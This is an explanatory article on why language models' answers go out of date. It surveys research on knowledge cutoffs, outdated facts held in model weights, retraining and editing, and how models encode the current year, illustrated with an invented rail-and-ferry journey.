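# Keeping a Language Model's Conclusions Valid as the World Changes

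## Where a model's information comes from and how it goes out of date

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. People use such models to answer questions, plan journeys, write software and run errands online. Much of that work depends on facts that change, such as a price, a timetable, the holder of an office or the contents of a shared file. The model gets these facts only from existing text, and a statement that was true when someone wrote it may have become false by the time the model uses it in an answer. Such a statement is called stale information, as distinct from an ordinary mistake, which was never true. To keep answers valid, newer evidence has to reach the model in time, and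 then change the answers it bears on and no others.

### Weights and context

A language model's response to a text depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences other units. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. They don't change after the model is released, even when a user tells the model during a chat that it did well. Makers could in principle keep training on each day's news, but training on new material tends to overwrite old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer describes it as no less inevitable in modern models than in the tiny ones of 35 years ago. In practice, makers train in large batches before release, so the weights contain information only up to some date, called the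 knowledge cutoff, which is less exact than the name suggests.

The other source is the context: all the text the model reads before it produces its next token, including instructions, conversation, documents and results from other programs. *LiveMem* (2026), a paper on models that run for long stretches, condenses the arrangement into one line:

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid C_t)$$

The program draws the next output $y_t$ from a probability distribution $p$ that depends on the weights $\theta$ and the context $C_t$. It has no separate input for the date or the state of the world, so the same weights and context give the same probabilities in March and October, even if the world has changed in between. A fact can reach the answer only through the training text or the context.

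The model also starts afresh at every call. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) describes how coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor assemble the whole context anew for each request, with nothing persisting at the model's end in between. Under Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers using Claude models resend the full conversation each time by default. They may also write the model's earlier replies themselves, in which case the model continues from words it never produced. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies offer to store a conversation on their own servers, but the main change is that the company, rather than the developer, then adds the earlier text to each request. OpenAI still bills every earlier input token in the chain as input. The values that the network computes along the way don't serve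 as a memory either, because a standard model discards them after generating its answer, as *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) notes.

The model has no clock. It does not run between messages, a state *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) calls "temporal isolation", and it can't take in anything new from outside while it is writing. It also can't tell how long its own writing takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which take about 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer's graphics card, though the text the model reads is the same in both cases. Software around the model can put a timestamp into the context. Without one, a reply after ten seconds looks the same as a reply after ten days. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) found in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that models by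 default proceed as though nothing had changed in the meantime.

Some researchers are trying to loosen the first of these constraints. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests models whose weights update as they read. It compares three cases: a frozen model that answers after seeing a whole document of up to 64,000 tokens, a frozen model that sees only the last stretch, and a model that updates some of its weights while reading the document in chunks, then answers with only the last stretch in view. The drop from the first case to the second measures what the model lost with the missing text, and any gain from the second to the third measures how much of it the updated weights recovered. This is still laboratory work. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay, the large labs are betting that they may not need weights that learn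 from use, because a long enough context could hold six months of experience in a job. The essay's author expects otherwise, as its title makes clear. If the labs are right, though, how models handle old and new text in the same context will matter even more.

### What fills the context

The text in a model's context can come from several sources and vary widely in age. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the maker or operator places at the start, and an operator may leave it unchanged for months. Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and adding them to the context, though the documents themselves may be old. OpenAI lists three ways for software to do this: a keyword search through another program's interface, a structured query to a database, and a search for passages of similar meaning in an indexed collection.

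Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search or a booking. The surrounding software runs the function and puts the result into the context. A model that calls tools and acts over several steps is an agent. Stored memory consists of notes that the software saves from earlier conversations and copies into the context of later ones, so an assistant can seem to remember a user even though its weights have not changed.

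The context has a maximum size, called the context window. *LiveMem* points out that once something drops out of the context, it can influence later answers only if some system brings it back. The opposite problem is that old material stays in the context. Mason examined 857 working sessions of coding agents, 54,170 calls in all, and classed 8.7% of the tokens as "stale tool results" that the software kept sending back to the model. These are results that the work had moved past, whether or not they had become false, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents read false information. It does show how false information could persist, since a file listing from the morning goes into the afternoon's calls word for word, with nothing in its text to show its age.

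### Correct reasoning from expired premises

"Valid" has two senses that are easily confused. In logic, an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn; she does not own a Honda; therefore she owns a Saturn. Suppose both premises are true on Monday, and on Tuesday she trades the Saturn for a Honda. On Wednesday the argument is still valid, but its conclusion is false. Reasoning further from those premises won't reveal the change, so somebody has to check which car she owns now.

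In ordinary speech, a ticket is valid if it still works today. A person acting on a model's answer needs it to be valid in this sense, which requires correct inference from premises that are true when the answer is used. A right answer doesn't prove that the model had both, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. For example, an assistant quoting last year's train timetable is right about any train whose time hasn't changed.

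The conclusions discussed so far failed because a premise stopped being true, but much everyday inference can fail even when every premise remains true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls an argument defeasible if it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so that additional information may defeat it. Deduction is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises $\Gamma$ entails $\varphi$, then $\Gamma$ together with any new premise $\gamma$ still entails $\varphi$. Defeasible inference is not monotonic. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the stock example of Tweety. Tweety is a bird and birds usually fly, so we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we have to drop that conclusion, although both premises are still true.

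The philosopher John Pollock called a fact of this kind a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. An undercutting defeater only gives a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. For example, a thing that looks red is presumably red, but if all the light in the room turns out to be red, the thing could be any colour.

People readily make such revisions. In an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989, participants read that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) reports that 96% of a group given no prompt to think about opening hours concluded that she would study late. In another group, which also read that she will study late in the library if it stays open, 38% concluded this, although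 nobody had told them that the library was closed.

Adding the missing condition to the first rule, as in "if she has an essay *and the library is open*", would have made the inference deductive and safe. This works for well-known conditions, but nobody can list every exception in advance, because many are exceptions that nobody has met or imagined, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in discussing laws of nature. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the same difficulty in artificial intelligence in 1969. They called the problem of deciding which conditions an event leaves unchanged the frame problem, and they needed a presumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Any assistant that answers in the afternoon from a page fetched in the morning relies on the same presumption, which is good for the location of a station but poor for the number of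 seats left.

A model can also fail by dropping conclusions too easily. Wilie and colleagues built a test modeled on the library experiment, in which some added conditions should cast doubt on the conclusion and others, such as "she also has textbooks to read", should not. Across about 30 models, those that were better at revising tended to do worse when no revision was warranted. The models date from 2024 or earlier and their scores are out of date, but a model that abandons every conclusion would still score well on a test that rewards only revision.

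### One journey and six dates

An invented example combines these points. A railway company runs a travel assistant built on a language model, and a customer, Ines, wants to visit an island on Saturday 19 September 2026. The assistant reasons as follows. The train leaves at 09:40 and takes two hours and ten minutes, so it arrives in the harbour town at 11:50. The quay is a ten-minute walk from the station, so Ines will be there at noon, 15 minutes before the 12:15 ferry. The arithmetic is correct, but the plan could still fail. Each row below describes one way this could happen, assuming everything else is in order.

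| Date in 2026 | What happens | What is different later | The error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | The training text ends. In it, the ferry leaves from the North Quay, ten minutes from the station. | In April the ferry moves to the South Quay, half an hour away. | Ines reaches the quay at 12:20 and misses the boat. |
| 2 March | The company writes the system prompt, with the rule that customers can get a refund until departure. | In July the company abolishes refunds. | The assistant promises Ines a refund that she cannot get. |
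| 11 May | The assistant stores a note that Ines travels with a bicycle. | She sells the bicycle in August. | The assistant leaves out a faster train that carries no bicycles. |
| Thursday 17 September | The assistant fetches Saturday's timetable. | That evening the railway moves the 09:40 to 09:25. | Ines arrives at 09:30 and the train has gone. |
| Friday 18 September | Ines returns to the conversation, and the assistant decides what to book. | The cheap fare, on sale "until midnight on Thursday", has ended. | The assistant still counts on the cheap fare and quotes the wrong price. |
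| Saturday 19 September | Ines travels. | Overnight a storm has stopped the ferries. | A booking that was right on Friday takes her to a harbour with no boat. |

Fetching the timetable again on Friday would correct the departure time but not the information about the quay, the refund or the bicycle. The assistant's text about the fare is still true on Friday, but the assistant lacks the date. However careful the assistant was on Friday, the storm could not have been in its context. A forecast might have helped, but only a later check would catch the storm itself.

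As in the library example, Ines can also be stranded when none of the premises has expired. Suppose the ferry takes only passengers with reservations that Saturday, and she doesn't have one. The train runs on time, the walk takes ten minutes, and the boat leaves at 12:15 as stated, but she can't board.

Travellers report errors like these. In Elliott Confidential's *Why the brave new world of AI travel planning is already broken*, Chris Dyer, an AI expert who planned a family holiday in Japan with several models, said that a ferry time was wrong, a temple was under renovation and a recommended restaurant had switched to reservations only. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635*, ChatGPT reportedly told a couple that the last ropeway down Mount Misen, also in Japan, left at 17:30, but the ropeway had already closed when they reached the summit. Neither account establishes a cause. The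 ropeway time may once have been correct, or the model may have made it up, and the two faults need different remedies. To tell them apart, researchers need experiments in which they control what the model read and when each statement stopped being true. They also need such experiments to determine at which of the six dates models fail, how often, and what fixes the failure.

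## Finding out where a model's knowledge ends

In the table of Ines's journey, the assistant's training text ends on 31 January. Makers publish such a date for many of their models, but it gives the age of the newest training text and little more. Most of the text is older, some subjects get less new text than others, and a model can keep giving an old answer after training on the new one. The answer itself may not show that it is out of date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes asking Meta's Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model answered from older, less protective American standards and expressed no doubt. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, two months after the cutoff that Meta gives for the model.

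### Which version of a page the model knows

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model's reported cutoff, which its maker announces, from its effective cutoff for each resource, which is the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. One model can have many effective cutoffs, so its knowledge of tax law might stop in 2022 even though its maker advertises 2023.

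To measure this, they took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They gave a model the first 512 tokens of each version and recorded how probable it found them. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the text and $N$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so a low value indicates text that resembles the training text. They averaged the values for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. Only the versions of the topics change from month to month, so a dip in perplexity points to the version the model predicts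 best.

The results depended on the training data. Three early open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were trained only on the Pile, a collection that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Their perplexity was lowest on articles from March 2020, as expected. The training data of RedPajama, a newer model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best matched the articles as they stood in mid-2019. FalconRW's training data excluded wikipedia.org altogether, but the model still learned Wikipedia articles, in versions from around January 2020, because other websites republish them.

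To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens of open training data, searched it for near copies of the articles, and matched each copy to the month whose version it most resembled. One cause was old text in the web crawls. Most model makers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl from 2023 contains many page versions from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the Wikipedia text predated 2023.

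The other cause was that deduplication, the step in which software removes repeated text, missed many copies. The makers of C4, a widely used dataset, removed any run of three sentences that occurred more than once, but two copies of a page that differed only in their spacing both survived. So a dataset often contains several copies of an old version but typically only one of the official new version.

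A comparison of two versions of Pythia supports this explanation. The one trained on a deduplicated Pile, which no longer deliberately included Wikipedia three times, had an earlier effective cutoff. The cutoff evidently depends on how often a version of a document occurs in the training text, as well as whether it occurs at all.

The low points were often broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading an effective cutoff as a spread of dates. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts wording, not whether it answers questions correctly. The models tested are now old, and makers may have improved their filters since. The method is also hard to apply to most commercial models, because it needs the probability of every token in a given text.

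### Asking about the news

Pęzik and colleagues used only the models' answers, so their method also works on closed models. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a model draft about 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 by hand, roughly seven for each week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. They told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when it didn't know. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer, and on a sample of 500 questions its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

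In order of event date, the scores form a series that should drop where the training data stops. An algorithm called PELT looks for such breaks. For shifts in an average, the quantity it minimises typically has this form:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\sum_{i\in S_j}(s_i-\bar{s}_j)^2+\beta m$$

The $m$ breaks divide the series into segments $S_j$, $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, and $\bar{s}_j$ is the average score in its segment. Each further break reduces the first term but adds a penalty of $\beta$, so the algorithm adds one only where the average shifts enough to reduce the first term by more than $\beta$. The number of breaks therefore doesn't have to be set beforehand.

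The study covers 35 models, and the researchers found no cutoff stated by the maker for 12 of them. The table shows eight of the others. The last column gives the share of questions that each model declined to answer after its final break.

| Model | Maker's date | Model's own answer | Breaks found | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
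| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Aug 2024 | Aug 2024 | Jan 2023, Mar 2024 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |

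The maker's stated cutoff date fits Grok-4 and GPT-4o well, but it is seven months later than the last break for Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten months later for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking the model for its cutoff is even less accurate. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was two years before its break, and Grok-4's was about a year too early.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first break may mark the end of an initial round of training, after which Anthropic added a limited amount of newer text. That may be right for some models, but 12 models from nine companies have their first break within the same fortnight in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished a round of training at the same time. The questions may become harder at that point, or the web text that all these companies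 use may become scarcer. Grok-3 and GPT-4o show no such break, which is some evidence that harder questions aren't the whole explanation. The last break is the safer estimate of where a model's knowledge ends.

Even the last break may not show where a model's knowledge ends, because developers train models to decline questions about events after a certain date, and a model may decline even when it has seen the relevant text. For users, though, a model that answers when it lacks the knowledge is a bigger problem. Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% of the questions after its break and scored an average of 0.14 out of 2 on them, so most of its answers were wrong.

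### What the makers now report

Anthropic has started to publish two cutoff dates for its models. As of May 2026, its *Models overview* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", while the "training data cutoff" covers all the text used. The reliable cutoff was up to six months earlier than the training data cutoff. The two dates were January and July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 4, they were January and March 2025. Claude Sonnet 4's last break in the news test, December 2024, is closer to its reliable cutoff, though this is only one model.

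Anthropic doesn't keep the two dates apart everywhere. Its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, which is the overview's reliable date, and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is the overview's date for the end of the training data. A reader of the help page would conclude that Sonnet's knowledge is a month newer than Haiku's, but the difference is six months by either definition in the overview.

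A later edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a single date, June 2026, for all four current models and refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for the two dates behind it. There, Anthropic (2026) gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, again meaning the limit of the model's most reliable knowledge. The Hub's summaries of the newer Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 give neither of the two dates.

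The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The model seems to be an older one that was partly updated, and the warning doesn't specify which part. The card for an earlier release, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, also gives March 2026 but has no such warning. If that model had the same 14-month gap, its users had no reason to suspect it.

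OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Although the date is exact to the day, it doesn't show how much the model knows about, say, that month's changes to tax law. The news test can't check any of these dates until Pęzik and colleagues add newer questions, because the published ones end in 2025.

### When the weights contain both answers

Even if the cutoff is accurate and the model has trained on a new fact, it may still answer with the old one. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a test of this, called evolveQA, from three sets of dated records: announcements about Amazon's cloud service AWS, updates to Microsoft's cloud service Azure, and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks.

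A language model identified the subjects of each document and grouped related passages to find details that appear more than once in the records with different values. For instance, the number of AWS regions offering the search service Kendra went from four to five to seven. The model then wrote a question about each such detail. For each model tested, the right answer is the latest one before that model's reported cutoff, and the researchers dropped any fact that had not changed by then. So each question has at least one older answer that used to be right. For comparison, they wrote 1,000 to 1,200 questions about facts in the same records that had not changed.

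They tested 12 models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google on 717 to 922 open-ended questions, depending on the cutoff. The newest model was GPT-5 mini. A separate model classified each answer as current, outdated or wrong. Each range in the table runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Records | Unchanged facts, open question: correct | Changed facts, open question: current | Changed facts, open question: outdated | Changed facts, multiple choice: correct |
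|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 19–55% | 12–30% | 37–55% | 53–68% |
| Azure | 15–50% | 14–29% | 31–50% | 55–76% |
| WHO | 32–71% | 24–51% | 23–45% | 63–76% |

On open questions, accuracy was 6 to 31 percentage points lower for changed facts than for unchanged ones. The exceptions were two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, which did about equally badly on both sets of Azure questions. GPT-5 mini scored highest on AWS, but it gave the current answer to only 30% of the questions and an outdated one to 43%. Overall, the models' answers were more often outdated than plainly wrong.

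The same models answered correctly 53 to 76% of the time on multiple-choice questions, compared with 12 to 51% on open questions. When a model had given an outdated answer to an open question, it picked the current answer on the matching multiple-choice question in 32% of cases for the WHO records, 41% for Azure and 45% for AWS. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the newer fact is in the weights but that the model fails to prioritise it.

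A model can give an outdated answer to an open question yet pick the current one in a multiple-choice question, because its weights don't store a fact as a single entry that a newer value overwrites. Training on "four regions" makes that continuation more likely, and later training on "seven regions" does the same for the newer number. If pages with the old number are more common, as old versions were in the web crawls, "four" can remain the likelier continuation after an open question. In a multiple-choice question, "seven" is already in the context, and the model only has to judge it against the alternatives.

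Guessing explains some of the gap between the formats, since a random choice among four options would be right 25% of the time, not far below 32%. A model might also pick the largest number because cloud service limits tend to rise, without having learned the particular limit. Still, the wrong options included earlier answers where there were any, and the models did pick them. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 63% to 48% on AWS questions that had an outdated answer among the options.

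The models may also never have seen some of the updates. The answer key is based on reported cutoffs. For Llama 4 Scout the cutoff is August 2024, but in the news test that model's last break came in March 2024. If it never learned about changes from the months in between, evolveQA would still count its answers as outdated. Nakshatri and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 8B with a method that uses a text's probability to estimate whether it was in the training data. For Azure, the method flagged 81% of documents from before the cutoff, but also 71% of those from after it, which the model cannot have seen. This suggests that the two groups differ, but it is weak evidence about whether the model saw any single document.

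In a human review of 100 question-and-answer pairs, about 92% of the reference answers were correct, and 80% of the questions passed every quality check. Those error rates are too small to explain the larger drops. None of the 12 models is from 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

Naming the exact product and detail in the question also improved accuracy, by up to 11 points, but adding the current date generally didn't help. Anyone testing a model should therefore ask open questions in the words that users would use. The railway company, for example, could list the dated changes to its routes and fares over the past three years, ask about each one with no documents in the context, and see when the model's answers stop being current.

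### How fast knowledge decays, and what more training can refresh

Researchers measured how models' performance declines over time before chatbots became common. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on labelled examples from one period and tested it on examples from others, using eight tasks. One task was to tell from a tweet whether its author was a Republican or a Democratic politician. After training on tweets from 2015, the model scored 91.4 out of 100 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. To compare tasks, the researchers fitted a line to the losses and took its slope, the average number of points lost per period. The slope was 7.72 for the tweets and 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review.

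Scores also fell in the other direction, with a model trained on examples from 2020 scoring 45.8 on tweets from 2015. These figures reflect more than expired facts, because the collection had over twice as many Republican tweets as Democratic ones in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Luu and colleagues also confirmed an earlier 2021 finding by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues that language models predict text less well the further its date is from their training period. The effect was strongest for Twitter and much weaker for restaurant reviews.

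The news test is more recent and shows a steeper drop. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell almost to zero at a single break, whereas GPT-2 had lost points year by year. But the news questions are about events that nobody could have known about in advance. An answer about who holds an office stays right until someone else takes over, so accuracy on such questions declines only as fast as the facts change.

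Retraining from scratch replaces all the weights but doesn't necessarily change the balance of old and new text, because this year's crawl also includes new copies of old pages. The Pythia comparison suggests that makers could correct the balance by deliberately repeating the newest version of a resource. This works for an encyclopedia with dated editions, but it's harder when only one short notice reported a change and hundreds of older pages still give the previous value.

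Continuing to train an existing model on newer text takes less compute than training a new one, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. When Luu and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra training on unlabelled tweets from 2020, its score on the tweet task rose only from 48.4 to 50.8, whereas replacing the labelled examples from 2015 with ones from 2020 raised it to 78.0. On a task with scientific abstracts, extra training on recent papers raised the score from 57.2 to 66.8, but training on papers from 1980 to 1999 raised it to 66.4, so nearly all of the gain came from exposure to scientific prose. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and these were classification tasks, so the numbers don't carry over to today's models. Comparing the effects of training on new and old text is still a good way to check any claim that an update worked.

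Further training can also change how a model responds to questions about the period after its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2 with a version that another developer had trained further. The original declined nearly all questions about 2025 and got none of its 15 attempts right. The other version earned at least partial marks on about a fifth of 252 questions about the period after its cutoff. The researchers attributed its full marks to guesses and scoring errors, so it had become more likely to answer without gaining relevant knowledge.

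Editing weights is the most selective method. An editing program takes one statement, such as "the ferry leaves from the North Quay", and adjusts a small part of the network until the model says "South Quay" instead. This avoids a training run, but somebody has to know which facts have changed and make an edit for each one. An edit can also miss the consequences of a change, because the training text states them separately. After the edit, the model may name the South Quay when Ines asks where the ferry leaves, but still allow her the ten minutes it takes to walk from the station to the North Quay.

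## Telling the model the date and keeping its standing instructions current

On Friday 18 September, the travel assistant reads that Ines's cheap fare is on sale "until midnight on Thursday". Retraining wouldn't help it interpret this, because it needs the current date, which changes every day. The software around the model has to supply the date, usually in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's own apps use the system prompt to give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. Changes to those prompts don't apply to the Claude API, which developers use to build their own products, so a railway company that builds its assistant on the API should add the date itself.

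A model with the date in its context can work out that Thursday has passed. It can also estimate how long ago its training ended and which of its facts may have expired since. But experiments show that a model can state the new date correctly while other parts of its output still fit the old one.

### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) uses two measures of the year a model treats as current. One is the stated year, which the model gives when asked. The researchers phrased the question in ten ways, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the model's most probable answers.

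The implied year comes from verb tense. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model that continues with "was" is treating 1960 as past. The researchers tried one year after another and recorded the probability of each possible next word. The implied year is the earliest year $y$ for which the present and future verbs together are more probable than the past ones:

$$y^{*}=\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}$$

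They grouped the present with the future because English often uses the same form for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verbs accounted for over 90% of the probability on average, so the measure leaves out little.

They applied it to 13 base models, which have had the main training on web text but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The implied year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The average difference for the perplexity method of *Dated Data* was 2.71 years, but that method dates a model's knowledge of Wikipedia and was not meant to find the end of all its training text. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense method's average error only slightly, to 0.75 years, and for one model, OLMo 2 7B, it gave January 2029, five years too late.

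The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 models, so the researchers could look for the source of the implied year. They counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the text. The counts alone gave an implied year of 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second. The implied years of the two models they tested also rose, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second. A model evidently learns its implied year from the tenses that writers used for each year.

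The stated year has a different origin. Before assistant training, OLMo 2 1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests with good answers, it answered 2023 to all ten wordings of the question. When the researchers shifted every year in those examples by a fixed amount, the stated year shifted by almost exactly the same amount. When they instead removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model settled on 2021. So practice in following instructions made its answers consistent, and the dates in the examples largely determined the year.

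### Changing one year without the other

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to set both years to a chosen target. They put "The current year is [target]" in the system prompt for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 1B that they had fine-tuned with a dated system prompt stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its implied year matched the target in only 1.7%. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

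They also tried fine-tuning on examples with shifted years and editing the weights that link years to tenses. The table shows the resulting implied year for eight targets.

| Target year | Prompt naming the year | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing the link between year and tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
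| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

Fine-tuning hit the target year exactly only for 2029, though it came within a year for 2041. Editing the implied year brought it to within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated year moved it to all eight targets but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023.

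The figure of 1.7% looks worse than it is for an operator, because nobody needs an assistant to act as if it were 1900 or 2250. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt named, so at most 12 of the 351 targets could have matched, and about six did. An operator would realistically name a date one to three years after the end of training, and the study has few targets of that kind. A prompt naming 2029 did produce 2029, but this is weak evidence that the model followed the prompt, since a prompt naming 2058 produced 2030.

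Newer and larger models gave mixed results on the same test. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B stated the right year every time, and its implied year matched in 53.3% of cases, the best of any model tested. The smaller Qwen 3.5 9B also stated the right year every time, but its implied year matched in only 1.1% of cases. Google's Gemma 3 27B stated the right year in only 29.6% of cases, compared with 98.6% for Gemma 3 12B. Operators therefore can't use a model's size or the results of related models to predict how it will respond to a line with the date.

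The researchers also looked inside OLMo 2 7B for an explanation. They ran the model on two prompts with different years and copied one small component of its internal activity, at the last token of the year, from one run into the other. The verb's tense usually changed to suit the copied year. To study the year the model states when asked, they switched off parts of the network one group at a time. Which parts mattered depended on how the question was worded. This fits the finding that neither edit carried over to the other measure, although the researchers searched only one model and may have missed a common mechanism.

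### Whether the date changes the answers

Customers don't ask about the verb tense after "In 2026 there", and even the year implied by that tense doesn't extend far beyond the phrase. The researchers also gave four OLMo 2 models the words "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which don't include the year as a number. The models still favoured the past tense, although those games took place in 2026, about two years after their training data ended.

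In the same study, van Adrichem and colleagues also asked more ordinary questions about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 models declined to answer 54% of these prompts and gave the answer that was right at their cutoff for 25%. The study shows that a model can state the right year and still use verb tenses that fit an earlier one. But the researchers did not repeat the factual questions with a date in the system prompt, so they haven't shown that such a model also gives outdated facts.

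An older study, *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024), is closer to that question. The researchers made 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The training data of Meta's Llama 2 ended in September 2022, but its answers agreed best with those that were right in 2019. The model did better when the researchers added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five example questions and their answers for that year.

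Fine-tuning on 5,000 such questions, with no date in the prompt, helped more, raising the score for 2022 by up to 62% of its original value. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model can't simply have learned the test answers. More likely, it learned to prefer the newest of the answers it already had. In another version, the researchers trained the model to begin its answer with the year of its latest knowledge on the question. If that year is right, the reader learns how old the answer is.

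The newer models in the evolveQA test, by contrast, generally did no better with the current date in the prompt. The five worked examples may explain some of the difference, since they showed Llama 2 what a current answer looked like. Putting the date in the prompt is an unreliable way to get a model to give the newer of two facts in its weights, but the model still needs the date to work out whether Thursday's offer has ended.

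### Models that reject the true date

Some models have rejected the date or taken real news for fiction. In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and couldn't persuade it that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Van Adrichem and colleagues quote him as saying that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. With search on, the model found the headlines he had described and accepted the date.

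Van Adrichem and colleagues also cite a 2025 post by the software developer Simon Willison. He asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024, and the response said that the date was in the future. The model's documented cutoff was June 2025, so its training data should have covered that month.

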